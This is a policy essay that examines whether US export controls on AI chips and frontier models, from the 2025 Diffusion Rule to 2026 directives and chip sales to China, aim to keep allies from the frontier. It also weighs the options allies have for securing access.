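Most of the foreign complaints are about the effects of the limits. In January 2025 the European Commission treated security as the real reason for the caps and argued that EU members posed no security risk. After the June directive, President Macron warned about relying on a service that someone else can switch off. Juliana Antonelli, writing about the November rule, objects that Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure now depend on a foreign power. All three complaints would still apply if Washington had never wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

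A commentary on the June directive in Mint, the Indian newspaper, comes closer to saying that blocking allies is the purpose. It argues that Washington now treats models as strategic assets, and that the next stage of policy is about controlling who gets to use them. But a government could want to decide who uses Fable 5 without having a view on whether India should train its own model.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, made the most explicit accusation. It wrote that well-funded developers in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier would resent being "deliberately kept a generation behind the frontier", and called this the rule's stated objective. Some defenders had implied that the caps hardly mattered because few of the capped countries were serious contenders. CSIS replied that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from forbidding it to try.

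### The Diffusion Rule's stated purpose

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Keeping that infrastructure in those countries means keeping it out of others, such as Poland and India, so their exclusion was part of the goal Sullivan stated, not a side effect.

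But his reason makes the sentence look less hostile. The New York Times' *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A* (2025) reports that he told journalists this capacity must not get "offshored like chips and batteries", industries the United States had since spent hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back. The White House made the same point when it wrote of "keeping frontier training at home" in describing the limits on where American and closely allied companies could put their chips. Both remarks are about Western companies moving their largest clusters abroad for cheap power and subsidies, and neither mentions a Polish or Indian laboratory.

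Officials' expectations of how the capped countries would use their chips are more telling. The White House wrote that the national cap would keep American technology "available to service foreign governments, healthcare providers, and other local businesses". It described vetted national companies as serving local, governmental and regional customers. CIO Dive reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters she wanted "ordinary commercial business in AI to continue uninterrupted by this rule". Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025) reports that she named the largest clusters and the most advanced models as the focus. Together, these statements distinguish ordinary applications from frontier training in almost the same way as the critics do.

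But in the announcement that quotes Sullivan, the Bureau of Industry and Security also promised that "secure and responsible foreign entities and destinations" would get the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models. A government that wanted to prevent all foreign frontier training would have had no reason to promise that. The promise might have been diplomatic politeness, though, so the text of the regulation is a better guide.

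### What the regulation shows

In its preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives two kinds of reason for the limits. The first is that malicious actors might use AI for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. The second comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. Poland is an unlikely source of the first danger, though chips or models might leak from there. But leadership is relative, so a country can keep it either by moving faster or by slowing down other countries, including allies.

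Concern about chips being stolen or diverted explains much of the rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* describes the exempted countries as trusted partners with a low risk of theft and diversion. CSIS infers that, besides being a loyal ally, a country had to meet an unofficial second test of having export controls and enforcement similar to America's. It describes the caps as a way to shrink the world's surplus of chips so that fewer could reach China. On this account, officials put Poland in the middle group because they doubted its customs enforcement, not because of its AI ambitions.

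The limit on training is harder to explain as a safeguard against chip diversion. A vetted company in Kraków that met all of BIS's security conditions would still have needed permission to train a closed model with 10²⁶ operations or more. Chips that the US government can inspect and locate are at little risk of diversion, so BIS must have had another reason for keeping this restriction.

The restriction also applied when the company trained abroad. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required BIS's permission for such training even on chips rented in the exempted countries. A Polish company renting a cluster in Frankfurt for frontier training would have needed that permission, so officials evidently cared about who was doing the training as well as where it took place.

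BIS explained in its guidance to cloud companies that helping such a customer train a large closed model created a "substantial risk" that the weights would go abroad without the required licence. This reasoning is partly circular, because BIS itself had imposed the licence requirement, which applied when the Polish customer took its own model home to Warsaw. The remaining worry is that China could steal a model more easily in Warsaw than in Frankfurt. That may be true, but BIS had already written security standards for the buildings that store such models.

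The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* offers a reading that fits this part of the text better. It argues that Washington was using its lead in chips as leverage to make companies and research institutes develop their models inside an ecosystem that the United States closely monitors. This explains why BIS required permission where it could have imposed a ban, and why governments that gave security assurances could double their caps. Both provisions would be unusual in a policy meant simply to block rivals.

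### Was the middle tier meant to stay a generation behind?

CSIS doesn't quote a passage from the rule when it calls this the stated objective. It takes the frontier to be 10²⁶ FLOP and compares this with 10²⁵, the level of GPT-4, so it seems to count a tenfold increase in training compute as a generation. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures, a tenfold increase takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years

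or about 17 months. BIS set its ceilings for vetted national companies about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the largest models to need. So BIS did plan a delay for these companies, although it was shorter than a generation in this sense. With the training limit added, "deliberately" is a fair word for how BIS treated them.

The view that blocking allies is the purpose fits ordinary licences less well. A company that bought chips under Poland's national allocation faced no general limit on training. With the whole allocation, it could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Officials determined to keep every middle-tier company below that threshold would presumably have closed such an obvious gap, though they might have relied on individual licence conditions or assumed that no single buyer would get all the chips. They also let anyone train a giant model under the ordinary licence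 and publish its weights, which would be odd if their main fear was a Polish frontier model.

The Biden administration most likely meant to stop companies in the middle group from training closed frontier models without American consent. That would make the blocking deliberate in the strongest of the three senses, even though consent was available in principle. Nobody can know how often BIS would have given it, because the rule never operated. The administration did not mean to block the 18 exempted partners, whose companies could buy chips and train models as much as they liked. This intention therefore supports complaints about the administration from Poland, Israel and India, but not from France or Japan.

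CSIS suggests that officials might have been willing to anger allies if they expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years and considered its spread very dangerous. Concern about the American lead also outlasted the administration. In April 2025, while the new government was deciding what to do with the rule, CNAS (2025) recommended several objectives, including keeping competitors from overtaking the United States while still enabling AI to spread. Two weeks later the Commerce Department dropped the rule, citing damage to relations with other countries as one reason.

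### The June 2026 directive

Two explanations of the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both give security as the motive, but they differ about the allies. Jacob Helberg, the American official who devised Pax Silica, said the brief curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Leicht thinks the motive was domestic cybersecurity. In his view, officials wanted the model switched off and used export controls because they were "the sharpest sword" available. He thinks they did not seriously consider the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage".

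Helberg has a reason to prefer the kinder version, since he has to persuade partner governments that they can safely depend on American technology. Leicht is an outside analyst inferring what officials intended, and he has long warned allies about their weakness. Neither man's account is strong evidence of the purpose, so it is better to look at what the government did.

The order looks hasty, and very little about it suggests a plan for allies. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which would have taken the model away from Americans too. They would have had no reason to start there if their goal was to deprive foreigners. The order came three days after the release, covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers, and made no exception for Britain, which had helped to review the model.

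The controls were also poorly suited to stopping allies from building their own superintelligence. They took away a product for 19 days but left every chip and researcher in place. Their predictable effect was to make national projects more attractive, which officials trying to prevent such projects would surely have wanted to avoid.

Leicht mocks the assumption that anything so bad for allies must be about them in some way, and the evidence from the first two weeks supports him. But "nobody considered it" can only describe the beginning. By 26 June, when Commerce restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, foreign governments had been complaining for days. Officials knew who was still cut off and chose to let American organisations back in first. For four more days, Washington knowingly accepted the harm to allies.

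### The November 2026 rule

The official purpose here is narrow. According to The National Law Review (2026), BIS wants to keep Chinese and other embargoed companies from using advanced American chips remotely, and to stop chips from being diverted in the five countries with new licence requirements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the same account on television that week. Speaking about China, he said that the proper chip restrictions were in place and that remote access "has been curtailed" (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

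The problem BIS describes is real and large. In early 2025 CSIS cited a forecast that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, that would be enough to power 350,000 to 480,000 chips if ByteDance used all of it for AI. The Diffusion Rule's default allocation would have given Malaysia about 50,000 chips.

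What BIS removed is a better test of its motive. The National Law Review lists the country tiers, the control on model weights and the special status for data centres among the parts of the Diffusion Rule that disappeared. BIS also dropped the limit on training closed models above 10²⁶ operations, which was the clearest sign of a wish to control who reaches the frontier. It kept the worldwide rule on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, so it was choosing which parts to drop, and it dropped the ones that would have been most useful for holding allies back.

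The exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries suggests that security is not the only motive. Fear of diversion partly explains the exemption, because BIS can punish an American parent company more easily than a Brazilian one. But BIS made no such exception for data centres with Chinese tenants, and it is odd to treat American ownership as a sufficient safeguard in Brazil but not there. Favouritism towards American companies explains the difference at least as well as security does.

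Under the same rule, a Brazilian laboratory may rent chips from the exempt American company nearby, train a model of any size and keep the weights, so the rule is probably not meant to stop Brazil from building a superintelligence. The drafters must have foreseen the harm to local buyers, since they wrote separate terms for local and American companies, and they seem to have accepted it. The rule could still be used to block allies, because BIS will judge each application partly by its effect on US foreign policy. That criterion is vague enough for a later official to refuse a cluster because it might be used to train a frontier model.

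### Selling chips to China

The Trump administration has offered computing power to China, the main US rival, which a government hoarding that power to keep superintelligence for itself would not do. According to a congressional report described by the Associated Press, by 11 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. The approvals followed BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that ended the presumption of denial for such chips.

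Counting each chip as an H100, the total is nearly 18 times the Diffusion Rule's default allocation for a country and about half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Tencent and its subsidiaries alone got approval for 150,000 chips, which could match Grok 4's training compute in a little over three months at 40 per cent of peak speed. The Pentagon says Tencent has ties to the Chinese military. It would be strange for the US to let Tencent have this many chips if its aim were to hold back allies such as Poland.

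Nvidia called its shipments to China limited, and by November it had stopped them, though it still held approvals. This hardly matters for judging the government's motive, because the government had approved the sales. The conditions it set matter more. The January rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China to half the volume shipped to US customers. Sellers must also ensure that filling Chinese orders doesn't divert factory capacity from American users. Washington was giving its own companies priority in supply, and the chips it let China buy were a generation older than those that allies could buy.

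So the approvals are incompatible with a plan to keep the world's compute in American hands, though Washington may still wish to stay ahead, and it might refuse an ally with little to bargain with while selling to a rival with plenty. The approvals are not evidence about the aims of the Biden administration, which had presumed denial for the same chips. Each administration reversed important parts of what the other had done, which makes it hard to believe that one president's caps and another's cut-off belong to a single long-term plan, as critics sometimes claim.

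### Selling the American stack

The Biden White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", meaning on American technology, and the Trump administration's export packages serve the same aim. Winter-Levy explains that the first supplier in a cloud computing or AI software market gets a lasting advantage, because customers build their systems around its products and then find it expensive to switch. Chinese companies may gain that advantage if American companies don't enter a market first.

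A government with this motive wants foreign customers to be dependent and may not care about superintelligence. It will sell chips freely, prefer American owners and operators, and try to keep Chinese suppliers out. The table compares this explanation with two others.

| What Washington did | Wanting to block partners | Wanting to stop leaks to China | Wanting to sell American technology |
|---|---|---|---|
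| Exempted 18 partners from the caps, 2025 | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Limited training by vetted companies, 2025 | Fits | Fits in part | Does not fit |
| Approved Gulf chip sales, from 2025 | Does not fit | Fits in part | Fits |
| Approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese companies, by May 2026 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Cut off foreign users of Fable 5, June 2026 | Fits in part | Fits in part | Does not fit |
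| Gave G42 until April 2027 to become American, July 2026 | Fits in part | Fits in part | Fits |
| Repealed the training and weight controls, November 2026 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Exempted American-owned buyers in five countries, November 2026 | Fits in part | Fits in part | Fits |

Since May 2025, the commercial explanation has fit US policy best, except for the June directive. It calls for some caution because a wish to sell could explain both generous and possessive terms. But unlike a wish to block allies, it predicts that Washington will allow the export of very large numbers of chips when the payment and ownership terms suit it. The UAE agreement is close to a direct test of that prediction. The reported terms would give G42 about 100,000 chips a year, twice the 50,000 H100s that a capped country could have imported in three years. If the chips are B200s, a year's supply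 would have more than four times the computing power of those H100s. Emirati ministries can also buy chips without a licence.

The evidence from the Gulf deals suggests that Washington wants the Gulf states to depend on the United States, but it does not show that Washington wants to stop them from building their own superintelligence. The requirement that G42 become a US company within nine months concerns who owns and profits from the chips. It would also leave the Emirates with less control over any frontier model that G42 trained, but the regulation does not show whether officials wanted that effect or even considered it.

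American commercial interests would conflict if an ally asked for enough chips to build a serious competitor to OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia earns the same from a European frontier laboratory as from an American one, so it would presumably lobby for the sale. The companies that sell models would gain a rival and lose its home market, and they could present their objection as a matter of national security. An ally therefore can't predict the decision from the preference for selling.

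## Whether allies should be kept from the frontier, and what they could be offered

If an ally ever orders enough chips for a frontier laboratory, US officials will have to decide whether to allow the sale. In December 2024, Winter-Levy described three camps, which favour control, diffusion and leverage. These are still the main options.

If Poland ordered 500,000 chips, US officials following a strategy of control would refuse unless they counted Poland among the few allies they trust with the most advanced technology. Winter-Levy expected this group to include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Under a strategy of diffusion, officials would let Nvidia fill the order so that American products were in place before Chinese ones. Under a strategy of leverage, they would set conditions for the sale. Some supporters of leverage, such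 as the researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, would ask only for AI safeguards, including incident reports and protection of model weights against theft. Others would also ask for unrelated favours, such as UN votes or military bases.

Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was moving towards using chips as leverage. This is hard to do well, because officials can drive buyers away by overestimating the value of American chips, or sell a strategic technology for very little by underestimating it. For Poland, the bigger problem is that Washington could demand more once Polish laboratories depended on the chips.

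The best strategy depends on how dangerous an allied frontier laboratory would be and how dangerous it would be for allies not to have one.

### Theft, haste and a single lead

One worry about an extra frontier laboratory is that its model could be stolen, since the weights of even a very large model fit on a single hard drive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth.

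How much risk one more developer adds depends on how good security already is. If n developers each have the same independent chance p of losing their weights in a year, one more raises the chance of at least one theft by

p × (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows the real value of p, but invented values show the pattern when a sixth developer joins five others:

| Yearly chance of theft at each developer | At least one theft, five developers | At least one theft, six developers |
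|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 41.0 per cent | 46.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 96.9 per cent | 98.4 per cent |

A sixth developer adds little to the risk of a leak if the other five are either very secure or very leaky. It adds much more if it is less careful than they are. If the first five each have a 2 per cent chance of a leak and the sixth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 10 to 28 per cent.

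This is a good argument for strict security standards, but not for a rule about nationality, because a sixth American company with the same security would add the same risk. Supporters of control reply that some partners are easier to spy on, and Winter-Levy relays their view that the Gulf states' protection against disloyal insiders lags far behind that of America's Western allies. That may be a reason to refuse the United Arab Emirates, but not Poland. History isn't clear evidence for keeping everything American either. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, but Belfield notes that several Americans also spied for the Soviets.

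Supporters of control also fear that a race among several powers would leave developers less time to test their models, because each would have competitors close behind. Agreements to slow down would be harder to reach too, since going from two powers to four raises the number of relationships to manage from one to six.

The best reply is that several American companies already race against one another and China, so an allied laboratory would add less pressure than the earlier entrants did. An allied government might also be more willing to slow down. By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had jointly called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). However, none of these governments had a leading laboratory to restrain, and some might change their minds if they did.

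The last argument for limits is that a coalition that is well ahead can stop to test a dangerous system without being overtaken, and has fewer sites to guard. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to hold that lead, partly because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which makes accidents more likely. But they want allies inside the coalition, and argue that even the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Their argument may justify discouraging a separate European project, but it doesn't justify refusing Europe a share in the American one. And although a lead allows its holder to slow down, the holder may prefer to go faster.

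Together, these arguments support having few frontier developers, with strong security and common rules. They support keeping allies out only if American developers are also safer than allied ones would be, which supporters of limits would have to show.

### Dependence, China, monopoly and consent

The main argument against blocking allies from the frontier is that an ally without a frontier system would have to trust whoever controlled one. Reed, introducing an interview with Anton Leicht, imagines the dominant power asking for land or a military base from a state that lacks the economic means to refuse. ECFR's *Capability club*, a policy paper for the EU, says that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

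Suppliers of other technologies have withheld them in wartime. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) compares this to a case nearly four years later, when the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran at the White House's request. In both cases, the users could not overrule the supplier.

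Defenders of limits can answer that allies have relied on American weapons for decades, mostly to their benefit, as Britain has with the Trident missiles on its submarines. That is a fair point about trust, but Britain physically holds those missiles, and an ally using a model on an American server would not hold the model.

A partner that the United States refuses may also turn to China. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia, after facing chip restrictions, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In 2024, though, China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself, so he thought it unlikely to export many. A refused country can therefore get Chinese models much more easily than Chinese chips. If it turns to China, the United States loses sales and influence, but the country doesn't gain a way to train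 a frontier model of its own.

Belfield's main concern about a purely national project is that rival states might fear a surprise attack and respond with sabotage or threats of strikes. He thinks allies inside the project would make such an attack harder to plan in secret. He also warns that a government that alone controlled advanced AI could use it to undermine democracy at home. These dangers are a better argument for shared control than for separate allied systems, because the owner of a European superintelligence would face the same temptations and rivals would have two systems to fear.

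Allied citizens also had no vote on the American project, though they would suffer if its system caused a catastrophe. A state doesn't need foreign consent to keep a dangerous technology to itself, but most countries did consent to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar arrangement for chips, in which only countries whose AI regulation passed an international inspection could import advanced ones. A country that failed would know why, whereas the Diffusion Rule restricted Poland without stating a reason.

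### How much depends on whether superintelligence is near

How people weigh all this depends heavily on how soon they expect superintelligence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defends the sale of H200 chips to China on this basis. It argues that superintelligence isn't close, because larger models were bringing only modest gains and the leading ones had become hard to tell apart, so strict controls mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers replace them. If superintelligence were close and needed the best American chips, the commentary says, delaying China by a few years could let American companies get there first and gain a permanent advantage.

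The claim about modest gains is much less convincing now, given how fast the best models have improved at simulated network attacks. But that progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, and the conditional argument still works for anyone who thinks it isn't.

The case concerns China, and only part of it carries over to allies:

- Lost sales carry over fully, because Nvidia loses the same revenue on a refused Polish order as on a refused Chinese one of the same size.
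- The risk of replacement carries over only in part. China has Huawei and other chipmakers to turn to, while Poland has none, so limits on Poland would work for longer.
- The benefit of delay is much smaller. The United States has less to fear from a Polish superintelligence than from a Chinese one, so the remaining benefits are fewer places to steal from and fewer competitors in the race.

If superintelligence is far away, the US has hardly any reason to hold allies back except to stop them from passing chips to China. The effects of a general-purpose technology spread slowly, and they depend on how well a country uses it. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses, including in factories and shipping.

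If superintelligence is close, Washington has more reason to guard it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government expecting its best systems to bring a decisive military advantage will want to keep them from third countries as well as from its rival. But the same prospect gives an ally more reason to want such a system, or at least a secure share in one. Expecting superintelligence soon therefore doesn't settle which government is right.

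How easily others can copy a breakthrough also matters. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman raise this question alongside the one about superintelligence in their essay in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) considers the speed of progress together with the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. He calls fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World", in which he expects the United States to restrict access to the best systems more and more aggressively. If the gap stays small, an ally can download a system that is nearly as good.

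Chip limits on allies would probably make the most difference if superintelligence is five to ten years away, because an allied project could build it in that time and a US refusal to sell it chips could stop it. If superintelligence arrives within two years, no European laboratory could have built it first, since the EU's gigafactories should open in mid-2028 and Leicht's coalition project would take four years. The UAE is a possible exception because it has money and can build quickly. If superintelligence is several decades away, the United States would lose sales and trust every year for a distant benefit, and by then it might no longer control the supply of chips.

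### Another Friday order

An ally could ask Washington for something short of full freedom to develop frontier AI, or arrange it with other countries. To compare the options, suppose the Commerce Department orders every American developer to stop serving foreign users, with no end date. This order would be broader than the June 2026 directive, which covered two models from one company, but it would not affect chips already abroad.

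| Arrangement | What backs the promise | First week | If the order lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or treaty for access to American servers | Damages or diplomatic protest | Service stops | No American model |
| Weights in the ally's own country | Possession | Service continues | The model is out of date |
| Supply-chain position | Threat to withhold machines or memory | Service stops | American chip production suffers, and allied buyers suffer with it |
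| Joint project under US leadership | Allies' right to withdraw money and staff | Depends on where the weights are | Allies may miss the next generation |
| Middle-power cluster | Members own it | Weaker models keep running | Chips age, and replacements may need US consent |

### Guaranteed access

ECFR treats guaranteed access to frontier models as the first thing middle powers need, but such a guarantee is hard to uphold. According to Winter-Levy's 2026 article, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos less than two weeks before the June directive cut them all off.

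A better contract wouldn't have helped, because contracts normally excuse a supplier from doing what the law forbids. A treaty would at least bind the US government itself, but Congress can override a treaty with a later law, presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and Washington would almost certainly insist on a national security exception. Even if the US broke the treaty, the ally would have a legal complaint but still no access to the model.

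A notice period would be more useful than a general promise. If Washington had to give six months' warning except in a narrowly defined emergency, a hospital could switch to another model in an orderly way. But the June directive would probably have fallen under the emergency exception, so the definition of an emergency would matter more than the number of months.

An ally would be better protected if it held the weights itself. Belfield suggests a joint project could send them to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would run the model locally under monitoring. A few dozen H100s can run one copy of even a very large model, so most allies could afford to run several copies. But if the Americans kept a remote key to the model, they could switch off those copies too.

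Local copies make theft more likely. If fifteen countries each held a copy and each had a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 26 per cent. One allied laboratory training its own model at the same level of security would pose much less risk. American officials would therefore be more willing to share last year's weights than this year's. An ally could keep its public services running on the older weights, but would still lack the best system in a crisis.

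Allies will also get better terms if they negotiate while American companies still want their business. Leicht warns in *Import imperatives* that countries which assume AI will be available everywhere may end up scrambling for access at the last moment, on whatever coercive terms the supplier offers.

### Mutual dependence

The United States also needs supplies from its allies, including ASML's lithography machines for printing chips, South Korean high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese materials, wafers and production equipment. Winter-Levy's 2026 article recommends such positions in the chip supply chain as the safest investment for middle powers, because they are valuable in almost every future and most valuable when AI threatens those countries most.

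Allies' own export restrictions would work too slowly to undo a sudden loss of access to American models. Washington can cut off a model within hours. If the Netherlands held back a lithography machine in response, the main effect would come later, when the factory that had ordered it made fewer chips than planned. Withholding memory would have a faster effect, because every new AI chip needs it and production would falter once stocks ran out. But neither measure would switch off the chips already in American data centres, and both would also hurt allies waiting for their own orders.

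Supply-chain positions are therefore mainly useful as a deterrent, which works only if officials think about the consequences before they act. If Leicht is right that nobody seriously considered allies before the June directive, even a strong Dutch position would not have prevented it. Leicht also doubts that mutual economic dependence can restrain the current administration at all.

Allies could announce in advance what they would withhold and after how many days. Officials would be less likely to overlook such a threat, but it might provoke the confrontation it was meant to prevent. Brookings' September 2026 article on middle powers advises against using supply positions to apply pressure for this reason. It recommends making the dependence more visible instead, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. That is sensible for ordinary disputes, but an ally that has ruled out retaliation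 has little means of deterring Washington in a serious one.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends that a group of countries including India, France and Japan make a different threat, to switch to open-weight models or European chip designs if Washington restricts access. The threat to switch models is credible because open-weight models exist, but the threat to switch chips is weak for now because European designs can't replace Nvidia's chips for frontier training.

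*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that allies help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI and military technology. The post admits that it is hard to see what Britain could do if Washington took the help and then refused access. Allies would have to deliver their help gradually, so that they always had something left to withhold.

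### Joint development

In a paper dated September 2024 and released in July 2025, Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI with its democratic allies and leading companies. He models the project on the F-35 fighter, which allied countries helped pay for. The size of their contributions affected how much technology they received, which contracts their companies could bid for and how early they got the aircraft.

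Allies could help the United States pay for frontier training and contribute researchers, chip machinery and electricity. Belfield expected that by 2030 a leading training run could take 10²⁹ FLOP, which would require about 33 million H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. He put the investment at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Belfield ranks this arrangement against a private and a purely national project on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding adversarial races and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says there is no consensus on them.

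The plan would start with a single pilot cluster and training run, then add a larger one with each generation of chips. Washington would make the final decisions, because voting by member states could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The clusters would be on American soil, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies could object or leave. Some would use the model through American servers, so a US order would cut them off like any other customer, but those with the weights stored locally could keep running it.

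The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally joining an AI project would not want to contribute most of its share before it received anything.

Paying separately for each generation would help, because the Americans would need the allies' money again for the next cluster. In a separate proposal for chips, Belfield describes a technical safeguard that would give each party a cryptographic key and prevent a frontier training run from starting until every party had approved it. Allies who held such keys in a joint project could block the next run if the Americans withdrew their access. The mechanism still needs research. Belfield also doubts that Washington would even accept a vote,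 so it would be reluctant to give Canada a veto.

Joining could also make an ally more dependent. In a later phase of Belfield's plan, other private and national projects would merge into the joint one, which might eventually become the only buyer of the best chips. An ally that then lost access could not turn to another American company or buy the chips to start again. Members would be safer if they kept the right to take their share of the hardware home when they left.

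Including allies has support in Washington. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. CNAS (2025) recommended enlisting Australia and Britain as trusted frontier partners through AUKUS, their security pact with the United States. It also wanted safeguards to keep some other partners from overtaking the American lead in computing power. So far, supporters of partnership have tended to make American leadership a condition.

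### Cooperation among middle powers

Allies can also pool resources without Washington. The September Brookings article calls its version "modular sovereignty". Members would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, and each would keep control of its own applications. The aim is to have enough alternatives that losing one supplier doesn't force a country to make political concessions. The article recommends concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care which country's laws govern the operator.

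A Japanese effort to build superintelligence would begin with Noetra, a project backed by 44 companies and organisations that is developing models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it depends on the United States for hardware. Its cluster would keep running under the Friday order, which covers models, not chips. If Washington also stopped chip exports, Noetra could continue until its chips failed or became obsolete.

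Brookings suggests stocks of spare chips, support for Japanese and Korean chipmakers, and open-weight models as a fallback. It accepts that none of these would close the gap in computing power with the frontier. They would protect ordinary applications fairly well but would be little help against a country that had turned superintelligence into a decisive military advantage.

Money is less of an obstacle than it first appears, at least for ordinary applications. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to shared AI systems, suppliers would have €20 billion of orders a year, twice the total public funding on offer for the gigafactories. That money would still have to buy useful services, so it wouldn't be €20 billion of new research funding.

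Organising a joint project may be harder. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American providers. Brookings proposes that members receive access in proportion to what they contribute, and that they decide large allocations by supermajority so that no single government can block them. Washington could still press members individually, by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to discourage them from taking part. A country that had already paid for its share of the machines, and had them on its own territory, would find it easier to resist.
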